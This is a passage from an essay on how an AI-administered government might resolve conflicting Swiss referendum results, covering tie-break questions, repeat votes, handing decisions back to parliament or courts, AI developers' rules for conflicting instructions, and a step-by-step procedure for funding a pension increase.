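People may vote yes to both proposals and still say which they prefer in a third question, the tie-break, which counts only if both pass. California's rule lacks this direct comparison between the rivals. San Francisco adopted a similar one in 1910.

On 8 March 2026 the Swiss used this procedure for two proposals about cash. Šedová (2026) reports in *Swiss reject "cash initiative" but support constitutional guarantee of cash supply* that 73.39 percent approved the counter-proposal and 54.39 percent rejected the initiative. On the tie-break, 62.63 percent preferred the counter-proposal, but this answer had no effect because the initiative had been defeated.

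The tie-break needs a further rule because a constitutional change requires a majority of the cantons as well as of the voters, and the two majorities might prefer different proposals. In that case, officials add each proposal's percentage of the popular vote to its percentage of the cantons, and the higher sum wins, as the Swiss government's *Cash initiative and counter-proposal* explains.

A government that uses a tie-break question is hard to accuse of ignoring voters, since they answer it before anyone knows the results. The main objection is that officials must spot the conflict before they print the ballots. A ballot with twenty questions has 190 pairs and 1,140 groups of three to check, and the conflict between pensions, taxes and borrowing appears only when all three questions are read together. Parliament also writes the counter-proposal, so it chooses the alternative that voters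 see.

Asking voters in advance can still help decide how to fund a policy. In March 2024 the Swiss ballot could have included a question about which tax to raise if the extra pension payment passed. Parliament had not yet agreed on a tax, so it would have had to do some of that work two years earlier.

### Asking again afterwards

Once a conflict has appeared, only the voters know which result they would rather give up. Voters who are told about the conflict can make that choice in a new vote, and their answer has the authority of a cast ballot. The Swiss vote of 2020 shows that asking again can work.

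Voters did not get to choose on free movement, however, until more than six years after the original vote. In 2015 an independent committee submitted an initiative to delete article 121a. The Swiss Federal Council's *Federal Council decides on basic parameters for counter-proposal to Rasa initiative* (2016) describes the government's plan to respond with a counter-proposal, and the government prepared two versions. According to Maiani and Boillet, the political parties opposed both so strongly that neither remained a serious option.

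Another vote can also fail to settle anything. Suppose the government asks the 100 voters to compare their three plans two at a time, and their second choices are as follows.

| Voters | First choice | Second | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 36 | Higher pensions, paid for with taxes | Higher pensions, paid for with loans | No pension rise |
| 34 | No pension rise | Higher pensions, paid for with taxes | Higher pensions, paid for with loans |
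| 30 | Higher pensions, paid for with loans | No pension rise | Higher pensions, paid for with taxes |

Voters prefer no pension rise to the tax-funded plan by 64 to 36, the loan-funded plan to no rise by 66 to 34, and the tax-funded plan to the loan-funded one by 70 to 30. If the government holds a vote between two of these options and then puts the winner against the third, the third always wins. A system that arranged the votes could therefore produce any of the three outcomes, each approved by a clear majority in the final vote.

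Critics of repeat votes also say that governments keep asking until they get the answer they want. The wording of a repeat vote matters as much as its timing. In 2020, "Should Switzerland carry out the 2014 vote?" and "Should Switzerland give up its agreements with the EU?" would have described much the same choice, but voters would probably have answered them differently. An independent human office should therefore write the question, the sponsors of the original proposal should be able to object to it, and the law should limit how soon anyone can repeat the vote.

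Frequent votes may tire people too. Swissinfo, reporting on the 2020 result, counted at least a dozen votes on relations with the EU and more than 40 on immigration in half a century, and said pollsters suspected that voters were growing weary. There is little sign of this in turnout, which was about 59 percent in both 2020 and 2026, compared with an average of 48.5 percent in the years 2020 to 2024. But immigration is one of the most heated subjects in Swiss politics, so turnout on it is weak evidence of whether people would answer hundreds of follow-up questions about drainage or school budgets.

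When turnout falls, a smaller group can undo a larger group's decision. About 29 percent of all eligible Swiss voters approved the 2014 initiative. About 37 percent rejected the end of free movement in 2020, so the later vote had broader support by this measure as well. If only 30 percent had turned out in 2020 and 55 percent of them had voted no, less than 17 percent of the electorate would have decided the result.

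More votes also create more chances for conflict. In March 2026 Swiss voters approved a reform to tax married people individually. In November 58.9 percent of voters rejected an initiative that would have kept joint taxation, according to Le News' *Swiss voters reject pension tax rise* (2026). If it had passed, voters would have approved two incompatible policies within nine months.

### Returning the decision to people

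Those who favor handing a conflict back accept the central objection that choosing between two majorities means deciding whose wishes matter more in this case. They argue that such decisions should be made by people the public can remove, or by judges applying law that those people made. The AI system is neither, so it should describe the conflict and its consequences and leave the choice to them.

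Citizens' initiatives exist partly because people distrust legislatures, so a legislature is an awkward place to send the result. The political scientist Bernhard notes that research has found rather widespread failures to comply with approved initiatives. Swissinfo's *Seven ways to circumvent the will of the Swiss people* lists immigration, protection of the Alps and paid maternity leave among the subjects on which successful votes later lost force.

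Armingeon and Lutz (2020), in *Muddling between responsiveness and responsibility*, argue from the Swiss immigration case that politicians avoid choosing between a popular vote and the country's obligations for as long as they can. If forced to choose, they may put the obligations first and blame outsiders for voters' disappointment. They could blame an AI system in the same way.

The law can reduce these risks with a deadline, a duty to publish reasons and a right for citizens to force a vote on whatever the legislature decides. It also needs an interim rule, because the system will go on paying pensions and collecting taxes while people deliberate. If that rule favours one side, that side loses its reason to compromise.

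Courts suit a narrower set of cases. A judge can decide whether two texts really conflict, or whether a result violates a constitutional right. If the texts do conflict and the constitution does not rank them, the judge must choose between majorities, as the legislature would, but with less authority to do so.

### How AI developers handle conflicting instructions

OpenAI and Anthropic both rank their models' instructions by authority, but they also need rules for conflicts that the ranking does not settle. Under OpenAI's Model Spec, a later instruction normally overrides an earlier one at the same level. If two principles at the highest level conflict, the model should default to inaction.

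Anthropic's constitution leaves more to the model's judgement. If a business gives Claude conflicting instructions, one permissive and one cautious, Claude should lean towards the cautious one. When Claude has serious doubts about a task, the constitution favours raising concerns or declining over more drastic action.

| Developers' rule | What it would mean for the 100 voters |
|---|---|
| Higher authority prevails | No answer, because all three results come from the same voters |
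| Later instruction prevails | No answer if the votes were on the same day |
| Default to inaction | Pensions and taxes stay as they are and borrowing remains legal, which nobody chose |
| Prefer the cautious instruction | Disputed, because voters disagree about whether debt or low pensions are the greater risk |
| Raise concerns or decline | The decision goes back to people |

The rankings work for companies because different people give the instructions and a text states who outranks whom. Votes by the same public have no such ranking unless a constitution provides one. An assistant can ask its user a question and get an answer within a minute, but a government may need months to get one from voters. The rule about handing decisions back transfers best to an AI-run government, provided there is a functioning legislature to receive them.

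### A procedure for the refused Swiss pension tax

The Swiss pension votes show how the five courses could work together. In 2024 voters approved an extra yearly payment, and in November 2026 they rejected a tax to help fund it. If an AI system administered the pensions, it could proceed as follows.

| Step | Who has to act |
|---|---|
| 1. Establish what each vote changed in law | The system, with a court for disputes |
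| 2. Make the December payment and leave VAT at 8.1 percent | The system |
| 3. Forecast the pension fund under several assumptions | The system, after a public office approves the assumptions |
| 4. Set the lowest acceptable reserve and a deadline | Parliament |
| 5. List and cost the ways to close the gap | The system, with anyone free to add an option |
| 6. Choose two complete plans and a fallback | Parliament |
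| 7. Write the ballot questions | An independent office |
| 8. Vote on both plans, with a tie-break question | The voters |
| 9. Carry out the result and publish a record | The system, with a court able to review it |

The first two steps are literal execution, so the system has nothing to interpret.

Forecasting is mostly technical. By Moneycab's figures, the pension system needs about 3.4 billion francs for the first payment after the federal contribution is deducted. But Parliament has to decide how far the fund may fall before somebody must act, because a lower reserve shifts risk from today's taxpayers to later ones.

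At step 5 the system should not use the tax's rejection to shorten the list. The tax's opponents disagreed about what should replace it, and some voters may just have disliked paying more in the shops. The responsible minister warned before the vote that a no would lead to benefit cuts, as Moneycab also reports, but voting no still did not mean voting for cuts. The system could survey people or predict their views to help parliament judge which plans might pass, as long as it published those estimates as advice.

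The fallback at step 6 is the hardest part to get right. If voters reject both plans, the payment will still have no lasting source of money, so parliament must state beforehand what would happen. It might choose a modest rise in payroll contributions. Opponents could fairly complain that a harsh fallback pressures people into accepting one of the plans, but without a stated fallback, the fund would run down. Parliament would also need a fallback that an ordinary law can create, since changing the constitution would require another popular vote.

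If parliament missed the deadline without choosing a plan or a fallback, the system should keep paying pensions at the legal rate, publish the date the reserve would run out, and refer the matter back again rather than pick a tax itself.
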